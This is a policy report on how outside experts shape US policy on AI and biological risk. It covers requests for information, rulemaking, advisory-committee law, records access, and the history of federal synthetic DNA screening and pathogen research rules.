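# How outside experts can influence US policy on AI and biological risk

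## How the US government takes outside advice on AI and biological risk

United States policy on the biological risks of artificial intelligence is a mix of executive orders, conditions on research funding, technical standards and voluntary agreements with companies. Officials in White House offices and executive agencies write most of it, often in interagency working groups, where staff from several agencies prepare or coordinate policy in private and without outside members. Much of the knowledge they need is in university laboratories, AI companies, DNA synthesis firms and policy institutes. Experts there reach officials through written answers to public questions, workshops, advisory boards, commissioned studies, unsolicited memos and briefings, and a few take temporary government posts. Each channel has different legal rules. An agency that proposes a binding regulation must give commenters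 a reasoned answer. In most other settings it has no duty to respond, and the public may never learn whom the officials consulted.

### Two concerns and many offices

The policy responds to two concerns. One is that general-purpose AI systems, such as chatbots, could coach a person with little training through laboratory work that used to require years of practice. The other is about biological AI models, which are trained on data such as genomes or protein structures and can design new DNA and protein sequences. DNA suppliers check orders for dangerous sequences, but the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the Commerce Department agency that writes technical standards, has warned that AI-designed sequences could get past these checks. *Artificial Intelligence and Biosecurity Issues* (2026), a Congressional Research Service briefing for members of Congress, cites this warning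 but adds that someone must still synthesise and test a design to find out whether it works. The two concerns call for different experts, such as virologists who have watched novices struggle in the lab for the first, and people who build protein-design models or screening software for the second.

Congress has passed no single law on biosafety and biosecurity. The Federal Select Agent Program carries enforceable penalties, but it covers only certain pathogens and toxins. The Congressional Research Service describes the rest of the oversight as a mixture of statutes, federal guidance and self-governance that varies with the experiment and the organism. Congress also hasn't given any agency broad authority over AI.

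Several federal bodies share responsibility for AI and biological risk. The White House Office of Science and Technology Policy (OSTP) leads on pathogen research and DNA screening. The National Security Council (NSC), the President's security staff, has traditionally coordinated policy on emerging technologies across agencies. The Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) provides most federal funding for biomedical research through the National Institutes of Health, and this funding is the government's main means of influencing laboratories. The Department of Energy oversees the national laboratories, three of which combine classified facilities with deep expertise in chemical, biological and nuclear weapons. The Department of Homeland Security assesses threats and plans for emergencies.

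NIST's role has shifted more than most. In November 2023 the Biden administration set up an AI Safety Institute (AISI) there to test advanced models. In June 2025 Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) and focused it on demonstrable national-security risks, including those to biosecurity. CAISI still holds voluntary agreements with the leading AI developers, according to *Who's doing what on AI security in the US government?*, a mid-2026 guide from Horizon, an organisation that places technical experts in federal offices. But a White House executive order on AI security that summer gave NIST only a consulting role and assigned the central decisions about advanced models to the National Security Agency. The Commerce Department became more central again in the following weeks. Horizon also describes the Treasury as a leading player, though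 it had done very little on AI policy six months earlier. The cause was a jump in AI's hacking abilities. A similar jump in biology could bring in yet another set of offices, so an expert who spends a year getting to know one office may find that another has taken over the issue.

The executive orders governing this work have been no more stable. In Executive Order 14110, issued on 30 October 2023, President Biden required companies to report on their largest AI training runs. The reporting threshold was a thousand times lower for models trained mainly on biological sequence data (10²³ computing operations, against 10²⁶ for others). He also directed the Department of Homeland Security to consult experts from AI companies, universities and independent testing groups in evaluating how AI could help someone make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. The order also called for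 a National Academies study and a framework for screening orders for synthetic DNA. President Trump revoked it on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office. Reports that agencies had already published remained available, but the order's requirements and deadlines lapsed.

On 5 May 2025 Trump signed Executive Order 14292 on gain-of-function research, which gives a biological agent new or stronger properties. In it he directed OSTP to work with the National Security Advisor and agency heads to revise or replace two 2024 policies, one on dangerous pathogen research and the other on DNA screening. The White House released the new research policy in July 2026, fourteen months after the order, and the new screening policy on 5 November 2026, eighteen months after it.

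### How a request for information works

A request for information (RFI) is a public notice in which an agency asks anyone to answer a list of questions by a deadline. It is the most open channel and among the easiest for an agency to use. Under the Paperwork Reduction Act, an agency that wants to put identical questions to ten or more people normally needs clearance from the White House budget office, after two rounds of public notice that commonly take months. The Act's regulations (5 CFR 1320.3(h)(4)) exempt general requests for comment in the Federal Register, the government's daily gazette, as long as people don't have to supply specific information about themselves, beyond their identity, to have their comments fully considered. An agency would therefore need clearance to send a standard questionnaire to fifty DNA synthesis companies, but not to publish open questions for anyone to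 answer.

Outside experts can best shape a request for information (RFI) by talking to agency staff while they are still choosing the questions, because staff settle the scope before any outsider sees the text. CAISI's *Request for Information Regarding Security Considerations for Artificial Intelligence Agents* (2026) is an example. Staff wanted to know how to secure AI agents, systems that plan and act with little human supervision. The RFI mentions biological weapons once, in a list of catastrophic harms that insecure agents might lead to, and none of its questions concerns biology. CAISI did invite relevant material outside the listed questions, so a biosecurity researcher could have responded, but would have had to argue that the topic belonged.

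The notice came out on 8 January 2026 and was open for comment until 9 March. It cited the statute that authorised the inquiry and gave the name and telephone number of the official in charge, which may be as useful to an outsider as the questions themselves. It listed 24 lettered questions under five headings. CAISI marked nine as priorities for respondents short of time, all about threats, controls and testing. It marked none from the last heading, which includes the question of where government collaboration is most urgent. Staff seem to have wanted engineering detail more than policy advice, and respondents can use priorities like these to decide what to cover in their comments.

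Comments then go into a docket, the public file for the notice, in this case only through the website regulations.gov. CAISI warned that it would post them "without change or redaction". This is awkward for biologists, because their best evidence may be an information hazard, a fact that could help someone cause harm once it is public.

The formal process stops after the comment deadline. CAISI promised to consider all relevant comments and told respondents that their answers "may inform" its evaluations and guidelines. It did not promise a summary, a reply or a date, and no law required it to. An RFI sometimes leads to draft guidance, a workshop or a phone call to someone who sent a good comment, but sometimes nothing visible follows. It is then hard to tell whether staff ignored a comment or used its best paragraph without attribution. Scholars who study whether comments change policy face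 the same difficulty.

### Rulemaking, and why most of this policy avoids it

An expert who comments on a proposed regulation has a stronger claim to a response. Under section 553 of title 5 of the US Code, part of the Administrative Procedure Act, an agency that wants to make a binding rule must generally publish a proposal, let interested people submit data and arguments, and issue the final rule with a statement of its basis and purpose. Courts have interpreted these steps as requiring the agency to consider and respond to significant comments, a duty the Supreme Court restated in *Perez v. Mortgage Bankers Association* (2015). Significant comments are roughly those that would call for a change in the rule if they were correct.

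Judges enforce the duty to respond to comments on a proposed rule. In *Ohio v. EPA* (2024), the Supreme Court suspended a federal air-pollution plan during litigation because the Environmental Protection Agency had probably failed to give a reasoned reply to commenters' objection. Nobody can bring such a challenge over an ignored response to an RFI, because an RFI does not itself lead to a rule that a court could strike down.

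Very little policy on AI and biology goes through section 553 of the Administrative Procedure Act. The section exempts matters relating to "public property, loans, grants, benefits, or contracts", which covers the main instrument of American biosecurity policy, setting conditions on laboratories' federal funding. Under the November 2026 screening policy, for example, anyone who receives federal life-sciences funding may buy synthetic DNA, and the benchtop machines that make it, only from certified suppliers, according to the Congressional Research Service. A second exemption covers interpretive rules and general statements of policy, which include most guidance documents. Guidance is not legally binding, though a DNA company with many grant-funded customers may have little practical choice about following it. Section 553 also does not apply to presidential orders, because the Supreme Court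 held in *Franklin v. Massachusetts* (1992) that the President is not an "agency" under the Act.

For half a century HHS voluntarily gave up part of this freedom. In 1969 the Administrative Conference of the United States, a federal body that studies agency procedure, called it "unwise" to issue rules on grants and benefits without public comment, because such rules greatly affect people outside government. According to the law firm Sidley's *Global Life Sciences Update* (2025), many agencies then volunteered to take comments on exempt rules. HHS's predecessor did so in an October 1970 memorandum under Secretary Elliot Richardson. This "Richardson waiver" committed the department to notice and comment for rules on grants and contracts. It also instructed officials to make sparing use of a separate exception that lets agencies skip the procedure for "good cause". In 1982 the department proposed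 making the commitment a formal regulation, but it never finalized the proposal.

Secretary Robert F. Kennedy Jr. withdrew the waiver on 3 March 2025. In HHS's *Policy on Adhering to the Text of the Administrative Procedure Act* (2025), he argued that the waiver contradicted the text of the statute, imposed costs and kept the department from adapting quickly. He cited *Perez* in support, which restates the duty to answer comments but also holds that judges may not add procedures to those in the Act. HHS offices may still ask for comments on grant rules, but they no longer have to unless another law requires it.

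It is debatable how much biosecurity experts lost when HHS ended the waiver in March 2025. The waiver never bound OSTP or the Energy Department, and HHS issued much of its biosecurity policy as guidance even while the waiver was in force. But before the change, a university could have sued over a new binding grant condition from the National Institutes of Health on the ground that HHS had skipped public comment. Now it would have to base the suit on a different statute.

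### When a meeting becomes an advisory committee

Officials can seek advice without opening a docket by inviting people in to talk. The Federal Advisory Committee Act (FACA) of 1972 determines when the people they consult count as a formal body. It applies to any committee, panel, task force or similar group that the President or an agency establishes or utilises to obtain advice, unless every member is a full-time or permanent part-time federal employee. Interagency working groups rely on that exception, so they guard their membership carefully.

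A group that falls under the Act must follow many procedures. Under the current regulation, reproduced in eCFR's *Federal Advisory Committee Management* (2025), an agency head who wants a new committee must state in writing that it is essential and that the government cannot get the information from another source. The agency must consult the General Services Administration, publish a notice, wait at least seven days and file a charter with Congress before the committee can act. It must also seek a fair balance of viewpoints on the committee. It must announce each meeting a week ahead, open it to the public unless a legal exemption applies, have a federal officer attend all of it, and keep detailed minutes. The committee expires after two years unless renewed.

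The distinction between an advisory committee and a set of conversations comes largely from a lawsuit over President Clinton's health care task force. In 1993 Clinton appointed cabinet secretaries and advisers to the task force, with Hillary Clinton as chair. Under it was a working group of about 300 federal employees, 40 temporary government employees and an unknown number of consultants. Physicians' and consumer groups sued to get into the meetings. In *Association of American Physicians & Surgeons, Inc. v. Clinton* (1993), the federal appeals court in Washington treated the First Lady as the equivalent of a federal officer, which kept the task force outside the Federal Advisory Committee Act. The court sent the question of the working group back to the lower court with a test. Judge Laurence Silberman wrote that a group is an advisory committee when officials ask it for advice "as a group,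 and not as a collection of individuals". The signs are an organised structure, a fixed membership and a specific purpose, though members need not agree with each other. A consultant who attends regularly and takes part like everyone else counts as a member, but one who comes once does not.

The regulation now specifies what officials may do without a charter. They may assemble people to give individual advice and hold workshops, roundtables and listening sessions. They may also meet small groups of experts, as long as this does not involve "regular meetings and collective recommendations". An earlier version, in the Code of Federal Regulations (2017), similarly let officials seek advice from attendees individually but "not from the group as a whole".

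Suppose an OSTP-led working group is drafting a policy on biological AI models, and five professors each brief it for an hour. All five recommend that developers keep data on the most dangerous viruses out of training sets. FACA does not apply, and it would not apply if the five briefed the group together, as long as the officials wanted their individual opinions. But if an official then asks the five to meet every two weeks and send an agreed recommendation by June, the government has created a body with a fixed membership, a purpose and a collective product, even though the experts and their views have not changed. Without a charter, public notice and open meetings, the government is very probably breaking the law.

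The five professors could lawfully reach nearly the same result if they organised themselves. The regulation does not cover committees that private parties create and that the executive branch does not manage or control. It also does not cover meetings with existing organisations, such as trade associations or advocacy groups, that present views they have already formed. So the professors may write a joint letter on their own initiative and take it to the White House together. The legal risk arises when officials commission the letter, choose who signs it or steer the drafting.

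If the professors sat in on the working group's own meetings and behaved like members, Silberman's test would count them as members, and the group would lose its exemption. Twelve years after Silberman's ruling, the same court narrowed this test for committees close to the President. Vice President Cheney had led an energy policy group made up of federal officials, and Judicial Watch and the Sierra Club alleged that outsiders, including energy executives, had taken part so fully that they were members in fact. In *In re Cheney* (2005), Judge Raymond Randolph held that a committee in the Executive Office of the President stays exempt as long as no outsider has a vote or, if the committee works by consensus, a veto. He wrote that even an outsider who changed the committee's mind would be no more a member than the aides who accompany a cabinet secretary.

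OSTP and the NSC both belong to the Executive Office, so the working group in the example could hear from the professors at every meeting as long as they took no part in its decisions. However, Randolph based his reasoning on the President's need for confidential advice, and that argument is weaker for a group that HHS or NIST runs. The ruling also would not cover the professors' own panel of five, because that panel has no federal members and its whole purpose is to decide on a recommendation.

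The Energy Department tried something close to this in 2025. Secretary Chris Wright picked five scientists who dispute mainstream climate research to write a joint report, and they met in private at least 18 times. The department argued that it had assembled them to "exchange facts or information", which the regulation allows. Judge William Young disagreed because the group had given policy advice and recommendations, and in January 2026 he ruled that the department had broken the law (Los Angeles Times, *Trump administration's climate skepticism effort violated federal law, judge rules*, 2026). The department's main penalty was disclosure, and Young refused to stop it from using the report or keeping it online. By the time he ruled, the group had disbanded, and the Environmental Protection Agency had already relied on its work in a proposal to repeal the legal finding behind federal climate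 rules.

Silberman had observed that courts rarely find that a group is a FACA committee over the government's objection, since officials control the form a group takes. Litigants still bring such cases. *Citizens for Responsibility and Ethics in Washington v. U.S. Department of Defense*, a complaint of 2 November 2026 by the watchdog organisations CREW, Public Citizen and Project On Government Oversight, challenges a Pentagon panel on future warfare whose announced members include Elon Musk. The organisations point to the panel's assigned subject, outside members and January 2027 deadline for final recommendations.

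The legal risk gives officials a reason to prefer separate conversations. Silberman thought a committee's advice carries political legitimacy because its members reach it together. Five separate briefings lack that legitimacy. Officials can follow whichever one they like, and no professor knows what the other four told them.

Chartered committees, the lawful channel for collective advice, are also becoming rarer. WPSU's *The U.S. relied on these science advisers* (2026) cites a *Nature* analysis that found more than 100 science-focused committees had closed during Trump's second term. It also cites a Union of Concerned Scientists count of 150 closures at science agencies in 2025 alone. One committee that closed, on long COVID, included doctors and patients and ended before it ever met. White House officials called the closed committees "redundant, unnecessary, or ineffective".

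Outsiders can still advise the government as a group in some ways. The President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology includes the technology executives Marc Andreessen and Jensen Huang. Its co-chair, David Sacks, reportedly held up an early version of the 2026 order on AI security, according to Horizon, though his personal standing with the President probably explains that better than committee procedure does. FACA also has a separate section for the National Academies, private bodies that advise the government on science. An agency may commission a study from an Academies committee and use its recommendations if no federal official managed or controlled the committee and the Academies certify that they followed the requirements in that section. The agency then avoids most of the procedure described above and can get a joint recommendation from outsiders, which it could not have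 requested from the five professors by email.

### What the public can find out afterwards

The channel also determines how much anyone can later learn about the advice. The Freedom of Information Act (FOIA) lets anyone request records from a federal agency, with exemptions for classified material, confidential business information and internal deliberations, among others. FOIA does not cover every office that makes policy on AI and biology.

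| Where the advice went | What the public can get | How |
|---|---|---|
| Answer to an RFI | The full comment | The online docket |
| FACA committee | Minutes, agendas, drafts, working papers, reports | From the agency, which may not insist on a FOIA request |
| Briefing or memo to HHS, NIST, Energy, Homeland Security or OSTP | The memo, slides, emails and calendar entries, less whatever the agency withholds | A FOIA request |
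| Briefing or memo to NSC staff | Normally nothing while the President is in office | A request to the National Archives, years later |

After Young's orders in the climate case, the plaintiffs received more than 100,000 pages of committee records and posted them online, according to the Environmental Defense Fund's *Records of Trump Administration's Illegal "Climate Working Group" Available Online* (2026). FACA also contains one of the few requirements to report what happened to outside advice. When a presidential advisory committee submits a public report, the President or a delegate must tell Congress within a year what the government did with each recommendation.

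Whether the public can obtain a document in an agency's ordinary files under FOIA depends largely on who wrote it. FOIA's exemption for deliberations protects memos within and between agencies, but in *Department of the Interior v. Klamath Water Users Protective Association* (2001) the Supreme Court declined to extend it to papers from outsiders pressing their own interests. An unsolicited memo from a DNA synthesis company to HHS is therefore easier to obtain than HHS staff's notes about it, and often easier than advice from a consultant HHS hired.

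NSC records are harder to obtain. FOIA does not cover the President's immediate staff or units of the Executive Office whose only function is to advise and assist the President. OSTP has other duties, so it handles FOIA requests like any agency. The appeals court in Washington ruled in *Armstrong v. Executive Office of the President* (1996) that the NSC is exempt as one of these advisory units, and its papers fall under the Presidential Records Act instead. Under that Act, the public can request records starting five years after a President leaves office, and the President can restrict access to some categories for up to twelve years. Much of the material is also classified. If a biologist gives OSTP a briefing paper in December 2026, a journalist may obtain it the following spring. If the same paper goes to the NSC and Trump serves out his term, the public cannot request it before January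 2034.

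## Federal guidance on screening synthetic DNA orders, 2020–2024

Companies that make DNA to order can deliver short strands within a day in many countries and gene-length pieces in about a week, according to *Strengthening a Safe and Secure Nucleic Acid Synthesis Ecosystem* (2025) from the Engineering Biology Research Consortium (EBRC), a non-profit public-private partnership. A customer with bad intentions could use the same service to build a dangerous virus or toxin without a natural sample. Since 2010, HHS has used voluntary guidance to ask suppliers to check what customers order and who they are. HHS did not have to take public comments on the guidance, but it did so in 2009, 2020 and 2022 and published accounts of them, so we can compare what outsiders asked for with what they got.

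### How suppliers screen an order

HHS's *Screening Framework Guidance for Providers and Users of Synthetic Nucleic Acids* (2023) gives the fullest description of the procedure, which has four steps.

1. The supplier's software compares the order with a public database of known sequences and finds the closest match. If that match belongs to a pathogen or toxin on one of two federal lists (the select agents list and the Commerce Department's export control list), the order contains a "sequence of concern".
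2. The supplier confirms the customer's identity, whatever the order contains, and checks the name against the government's list of people and companies under trade restrictions.
3. If the order contains a sequence of concern, staff follow up. They ask what the customer plans to do with the DNA and look for evidence of a real research programme, such as an employer, a biosafety officer, publications or a grant number.
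4. If doubts remain, the supplier refuses the order and contacts the weapons of mass destruction coordinator at the nearest FBI field office. It keeps its records for at least three years, including those of flagged orders that it decided to fill.

Most of the argument has been about the matching method, called "best match". The software examines an order in windows of 200 nucleotides, the letters of DNA or RNA. It can also translate each window into the 66 amino acids it could encode in each of six reading frames (three starting points on each of the two strands). The best match is the known sequence that shares the highest percentage of letters with the window, however low that percentage is. The supplier disregards a match that also occurs in an unlisted organism. Dangerous microbes share many genes with harmless ones, so without this exception staff would have to investigate many innocent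 orders.

### The 2010 guidance and the complaint about best match

In 2009, five companies with most of the gene-synthesis capacity of the time formed the International Gene Synthesis Consortium (IGSC) and adopted a joint screening protocol, before HHS published its own draft guidance that November. The IGSC protocol also relies on best match, according to *Preventing the Misuse of DNA Synthesis*, a report from the Institute for Progress, a Washington policy institute. HHS took comments on its draft for 60 days and received 22 responses, which an interagency working group reviewed, according to HHS's *Screening Framework Guidance for Providers of Synthetic Double-Stranded DNA* (2010) in the Federal Register. One response summarized a meeting that the American Association for the Advancement of Science had held on the draft.

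HHS published topic-by-topic replies to the comments with the final guidance and accepted several practical requests. It removed unusually large or repeated orders from the draft's list of warning signs after suppliers and customers explained that such orders were routine. It extended the guidance from commercial suppliers to all suppliers. It also dropped an exemption for orders shorter than 200 base pairs (units of DNA length), conceding that the limit had no scientific justification. HHS refused to create an appeal process for customers whose orders a company had declined, or to recommend particular software.

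Sequence screening drew the most comments. Critics argued that the "best match" method was easy to get around and weaker than what some companies already did. Because it considers only the closest match, it can miss a gene from an unlisted organism that closely resembles a dangerous gene from a listed one. Some critics wanted the government to base screening on a curated database of dangerous sequences. Others wanted a "top homology" method, in which human reviewers examine every match above a set threshold.

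HHS kept best match. It replied that both alternatives depended on clear criteria for what makes a sequence dangerous, and that scientists did not yet know enough about how pathogens cause disease to write those criteria. Without them, suppliers would flag orders inconsistently. HHS added that best match met the guidance's stated goal of finding sequences unique to listed agents. This made the method hard to criticize, since many critics were really objecting to the goal. But HHS let companies use any method they judged equivalent or superior.

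### The 2020 request for information

Ten years later, HHS published a request for information in the Federal Register (2020) on 26 August, asking whether and how it should change the guidance. It issued a second notice that November and accepted comments for more than 120 days in all.

HHS later published a summary of the responses but did not say how many it had received. Most respondents wanted screening to go beyond the two federal lists. Most also wanted a screening window shorter than 200 base pairs, so that software could find small dangerous fragments inside longer harmless sequences. Several suggested 40 to 50 base pairs. All respondents wanted HHS to cover RNA and single-stranded DNA as well as double-stranded DNA, since laboratories can easily convert one into another.

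They also said that screening cost about $15 an order, largely because a company needed someone with a doctorate in bioinformatics to interpret the matches. That cost had stayed flat while the price of DNA fell, so screening was taking a growing share of each sale. Respondents said the main extra cost of follow-up came from "housekeeping genes", which run a cell's basic functions and may be harmless even when they come from a listed pathogen.

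In its 2022 draft, HHS accepted nearly all the requests to widen the guidance but was less willing to take on work itself. Respondents all said that a curated database of regulated sequences would be extremely valuable, and some wanted the government to maintain one permanently, with same-day updates. HHS instead wrote recommendations that did not depend on a database and encouraged others to build one. To reduce suppliers' work, it advised customers to declare sequences of concern when ordering and to send proof of their legitimacy.

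### The 2022 draft and the 2023 guidance

HHS published the draft on 29 April 2022 and allowed 60 days for comment. On its online form, which accepted only plain text of up to 25,000 characters, HHS asked people not to identify themselves or their organisations. HHS's *Responses to Federal Register Notice, Screening Framework Guidance* contains 26 numbered responses labelled only by sector, at least nine of them "Industry". Some respondents can still be identified. One company left its name in its text, and the American Society of Gene and Cell Therapy posted its letter online as *Screening Framework for Providers of Synthetic Double-Stranded DNA* (2022), which matches response 15.

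An interagency working group led by HHS's preparedness office considered the comments. In its *Frequently Asked Questions*, HHS had promised a final text by early 2023, but it did not publish the guidance until 13 October 2023. Several provisions had changed in the direction commenters wanted.

| Subject | 2022 draft | Objections | 2023 guidance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest strand to screen | 50 nucleotides, or 20 for orders of a micromole or more | False alarms multiply below 30 to 40 nucleotides, and gene assembly needs far less than a micromole | 200 nucleotides, falling to 50 within three years, with no rule on quantity |
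| Benchtop DNA synthesisers | Capability for a secure internet connection to screen sequences | Hacking, loss of trade secrets, laboratories that work offline | Built-in screening, with no explicit call for an internet connection |
| Transfers between laboratories | Report them back up the supply chain | Confidentiality and workload | Keep a record, with no report to the supplier |
| Record keeping | Eight years | Select agent rules require only three | Three years, or longer if not an undue burden |

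One company got its wording into the guidance. In Response 6, it pointed out that HHS had endorsed BLAST, the standard sequence-matching software, in one place and alternative methods in another, which readers could find contradictory. It offered a single sentence covering both, and HHS used it almost word for word. The company also suggested that organisations "define and document" their criteria for sequences of concern, and HHS put that phrase in a footnote. Both edits made the text clearer and required no government spending.

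Companies disagreed about whether benchtop synthesisers, which let a laboratory make DNA without placing an order, should have to connect to the internet. A large DNA supplier argued that they should, so that their screening matched its own. A manufacturer of such machines replied that some customers could not or would not connect them, and that it could check customers when they bought its proprietary chemicals. Each company was asking for rules that would cost the other more. An academic, in response 17, sided with the supplier on security grounds, because a machine that nobody can update cannot screen for newly discovered threats. HHS did not ask for an internet connection, but it did ask for regularly updated screening and real-time reporting of flagged sequences, which would be hard to do offline.

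The same academic asked suppliers to treat all mammalian and bird viruses as sequences of concern, because pandemic viruses could kill far more people than agents such as anthrax that do not spread on their own. HHS did not adopt this proposal. As Response 17 had urged, however, it asked manufacturers to consider encrypted screening, which protects a customer's trade secrets, and to guard against tampering with a machine's chemicals.

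Commenters again failed to get a government database of "sequences of concern". The draft had extended that term to any sequence that contributes to disease or toxicity, even from unlisted organisms. Companies objected that nobody had a list of such sequences and that a standard they could not meet might expose them to lawsuits. HHS kept the broader definition as something to adopt "as soon as it is practical", and encouraged industry groups to build the database. Such a database would pose a real security problem, because a catalogue of what makes pathogens dangerous is itself an information hazard. But HHS had now turned down versions of this request three times, each time leaving the work to the companies.

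### The 2024 White House framework

Seventeen days after HHS issued its guidance, President Biden signed Executive Order 14110, which required OSTP to write a screening framework with eight departments and agencies. The Fast Track Action Committee on Synthetic Nucleic Acid Procurement Screening, an interagency group under the National Science and Technology Council, produced the framework by April 2024. The White House coordinates science policy through the council.

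The committee adopted much of HHS's text, including the definition of a sequence of concern and the move to 50 nucleotides by October 2026. But OSTP added a requirement that researchers with federal funding buy synthetic DNA and RNA only from suppliers that publicly attested to following the framework. The 2022 commenters had helped shape a voluntary document, and two years later their changes were part of a funding condition. An expert who had skipped the HHS consultation because the guidance was voluntary would have missed the best opportunity to influence the later rule.

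Outsiders had less opportunity to comment on the framework itself. OSTP released it with an email address for feedback on "interpreting and/or implementing" the policy, and warned that it would not answer every message. The feedback might lead to a list of frequently asked questions. The Centers for Disease Control and Prevention did invite formal comments, until 23 September, on a standard form for suppliers' attestations, as the Paperwork Reduction Act required (CDC (2024)).

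OSTP revised the framework that September. Suppliers could now keep a list of "exempted sequences", which meet the definition of sequences of concern but pose no known risk of disease or toxicity, and could skip the legitimacy check for customers who ordered them. This solved much of the housekeeping-gene problem that companies had described in 2020. However, one industry respondent had argued in 2022 that an order for a listed pathogen's housekeeping genes is informative, because few people need them unless they are rebuilding the pathogen. OSTP also gave federally funded researchers until April 2025 to comply and clarified what a supplier's attestation must contain.

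### The NIST and EBRC meetings

Executive Order 14110 also directed NIST to work with industry on best practices and on ways to test whether screening meets a standard. With NIST funding, EBRC ran six two-hour online workshops from April to August 2024 and a two-day meeting in Bethesda, Maryland, in September. DNA suppliers, developers of screening software, academic and industry researchers, policymakers and security specialists took part. In most sessions, participants heard short talks, discussed prepared questions and typed their views into shared worksheets.

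A planning committee met regularly to advise on workshop topics. Its 12 members outside EBRC's staff included three NIST officials and two from HHS, one of them Matthew Sharkey, the contact person for the 2023 guidance. It also included employees of Twist Bioscience, which makes DNA, and Aclid, which develops screening software, as well as people from research contractors and a national laboratory. No advocacy organisation had a seat. Regular meetings of this kind between officials and outsiders could raise questions under the Federal Advisory Committee Act. The Act probably did not apply because EBRC convened the committee, though NIST helped choose the workshop topics.

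Commenters had pointed out in 2022 that suppliers had no agreed way to measure how well their screening worked, and the participants worked on this gap. One supplier had asked HHS to recommend that companies calculate sensitivity, the share of dangerous sequences that a system flags, and specificity, the share of harmless sequences that it lets through. Both matter because dangerous orders are rare. Suppose a company receives 100,000 sequences, 100 of them dangerous, and its software scores 99 per cent on both measures. It will catch 99 of the 100 dangerous sequences but also flag 999 harmless ones, each of which may need an expert's time.

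A test dataset lets a company check its system against sequences whose correct classification is already known. At the first workshop, suppliers and software developers told EBRC they needed some test sets to check conformity with OSTP's requirements and others to show where companies classified the same sequence differently. NIST developed a set for checking conformity, with a plan for an independent third party to confirm that suppliers' screening was good enough to support an attestation. NIST also led the drafting of a guide to what suppliers should document, with input from EBRC, the IGSC and workshop participants.

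The meetings did not settle what counts as a sequence of concern. Participants in EBRC's ranking exercise put the type and scale of harm first, ahead of the species affected and the potential for use as a weapon. They disagreed about how accessible a database of such sequences should be, and did not resolve who would fund it or decide what went in. EBRC also warned that AI design tools could produce sequences that work like a known toxin but look quite different from it. The 2010 critics had used natural genes to make a similar complaint about best match.

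EBRC concluded in a January 2025 report that self-attestation was appropriate for the time being, because no federal agency had both the authority and the capability to verify suppliers' screening. By 20 December 2024, the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security had listed attestations from 12 suppliers in four countries. EBRC recommended that Congress direct NIST to continue the work, that the government support a lasting public-private effort to define sequences of concern, and that the AI Safety Institute help industry test screening against AI-designed sequences. By the time the report came out, President Trump had revoked the order behind the project. The framework stayed in place at first, but in May 2025 Trump told OSTP to revise or replace it within 90 days. The White House did not release the new policy until November 2026.

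### Which route had more influence, and for whom

Comments changed more of the policy's text than the workshops did. Outsiders used them to get the 20-nucleotide threshold and the duty to report transfers removed and the record-keeping period shortened, and in one case supplied a sentence of the final guidance. The workshops had more influence on how suppliers would show that they were following the policy. Participants helped shape a test and a guide, the kind of practical help that companies had requested in comments but not received from HHS. OSTP also made its September revisions around the time the workshops ended, and EBRC called the revisions very useful, but the timing does not show that the workshops caused them.

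The workshops had a large advantage unrelated to their format, because the executive order already required NIST to do the work and NIST was paying for it. The two routes also overlapped. In June 2022 EBRC held a two-day workshop on HHS's draft and turned the discussion into its *Public Comment on Oligo Synthesis Screening* (2022), which suggested that NIST could support screening standards and discussed limiting purchases made with federal research money to suppliers that screened. Both ideas became policy within two years, and EBRC received the NIST funding. That does not prove that officials took the ideas from EBRC, which described the funding condition as something many people had already proposed.

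The joint work favoured the companies it was meant to govern in some ways. Suppliers vouched for their own compliance, and their trade group helped with the guide for doing so. But established suppliers had often asked for stricter rules than they got. In response 18, an industry group, evidently the IGSC, said that it already required members to keep records for eight years, and it wanted outside experts to try to slip dangerous orders past companies' screening. Several companies had also welcomed the 50-nucleotide threshold that HHS then postponed. The established suppliers' interests largely coincided with the public's on this, because they already paid for screening. Stricter rules would mostly raise costs for competitors that did not, and the funding condition would bring federal customers to the suppliers that did.

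They were more likely to conflict when the established suppliers themselves would bear new costs, as with the 20-nucleotide threshold and the broader definition of a sequence of concern. HHS dropped the threshold and delayed the broader definition. But the objections had technical merit. In experiments described in a joint academic and industry response, false alarms rose notably below 30 nucleotides, so HHS may simply have accepted a good argument.

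Outside verification is harder to ask of suppliers, because an audit could cost them money and expose their failures. EBRC recommended that a trusted third party administer conformity tests within a year. For checks on a company's whole screening process, including record inspections or undercover test orders, it asked suppliers only to consider what an ideal approach might look like and perhaps to try some approaches with partners.

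## Rules for dangerous pathogen research, 2022–2026

Two administrations have rewritten the federal rules on dangerous pathogen research since 2022. The Biden administration consulted a public advisory board and then published a request for information before issuing its policy in May 2024. The Trump administration replaced that policy in July 2026, using definitions that Trump had mostly set in a 2025 executive order. Both policies deal with laboratory work that could make a pathogen more dangerous, and both administrations also had to decide how to treat in silico research, which is done entirely on computers.

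### The advisory board's review

The National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity (NSABB) advises the government on biological research that someone could misuse. It is chartered under the Federal Advisory Committee Act, so its outside members can lawfully give officials joint recommendations. The government created it in 2004 on the advice of a National Academies committee led by the geneticist Gerald Fink. Fink's committee also listed seven kinds of experiment that it thought experts should review in advance, such as those that would make a vaccine ineffective or let a pathogen infect new species.

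In February 2022 officials asked the board to assess two overlapping sets of rules. One covered "dual use research of concern", legitimate research that someone could directly misapply to cause harm, and applied to only 15 agents and toxins. The other covered work expected to produce an enhanced version of a "potential pandemic pathogen", a pathogen likely to be highly transmissible and highly virulent. The public could watch the board's meetings and send comments. NIH also held an open online meeting on the dual-use rules on 29 June 2022. One of the meeting's three sessions was about anticipating the future, according to *Join the NIH Virtual DURC Stakeholder Engagement Meeting* (2022), a notice from CITI Program, a research-ethics training provider.

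The board approved its report in January 2023 and published it that March. The board recommended combining the two sets of rules and dropping the list of 15 agents, so that the dual-use rules would cover any human, animal or plant pathogen. It wanted the pandemic rules to cover work that could turn any pathogen, even one that started out mild, into a severe threat. It also wanted to end blanket exemptions for disease surveillance and vaccine development. Many microbiologists feared that rules this broad would also apply to routine work.

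### The 2023 request for information

OSTP followed the board's report with a request for information in September 2023, which included possible definitions and a category for computational models that could lead to the design of enhanced pathogens or toxins. Respondents could therefore argue about specific wording, as commenters had done with HHS's 2022 draft on DNA screening.

The Institute for Progress' *Mitigating Risks from Dual-Use Research* (2023), filed on 11 October, supported the board's recommendations overall and agreed with the proposed category for computational work. The institute wanted the policy to name the kinds of software whose public release the government would restrict, such as algorithms that predict how virulent or transmissible a pathogen will be. It also asked OSTP to reconsider whether developers should release the most advanced biological design tools as open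 source, for anyone to download and modify. Because the field was changing quickly, it proposed that NSABB study possible safeguards or that the government convene a workshop of industry and academic experts, which could meet regularly.

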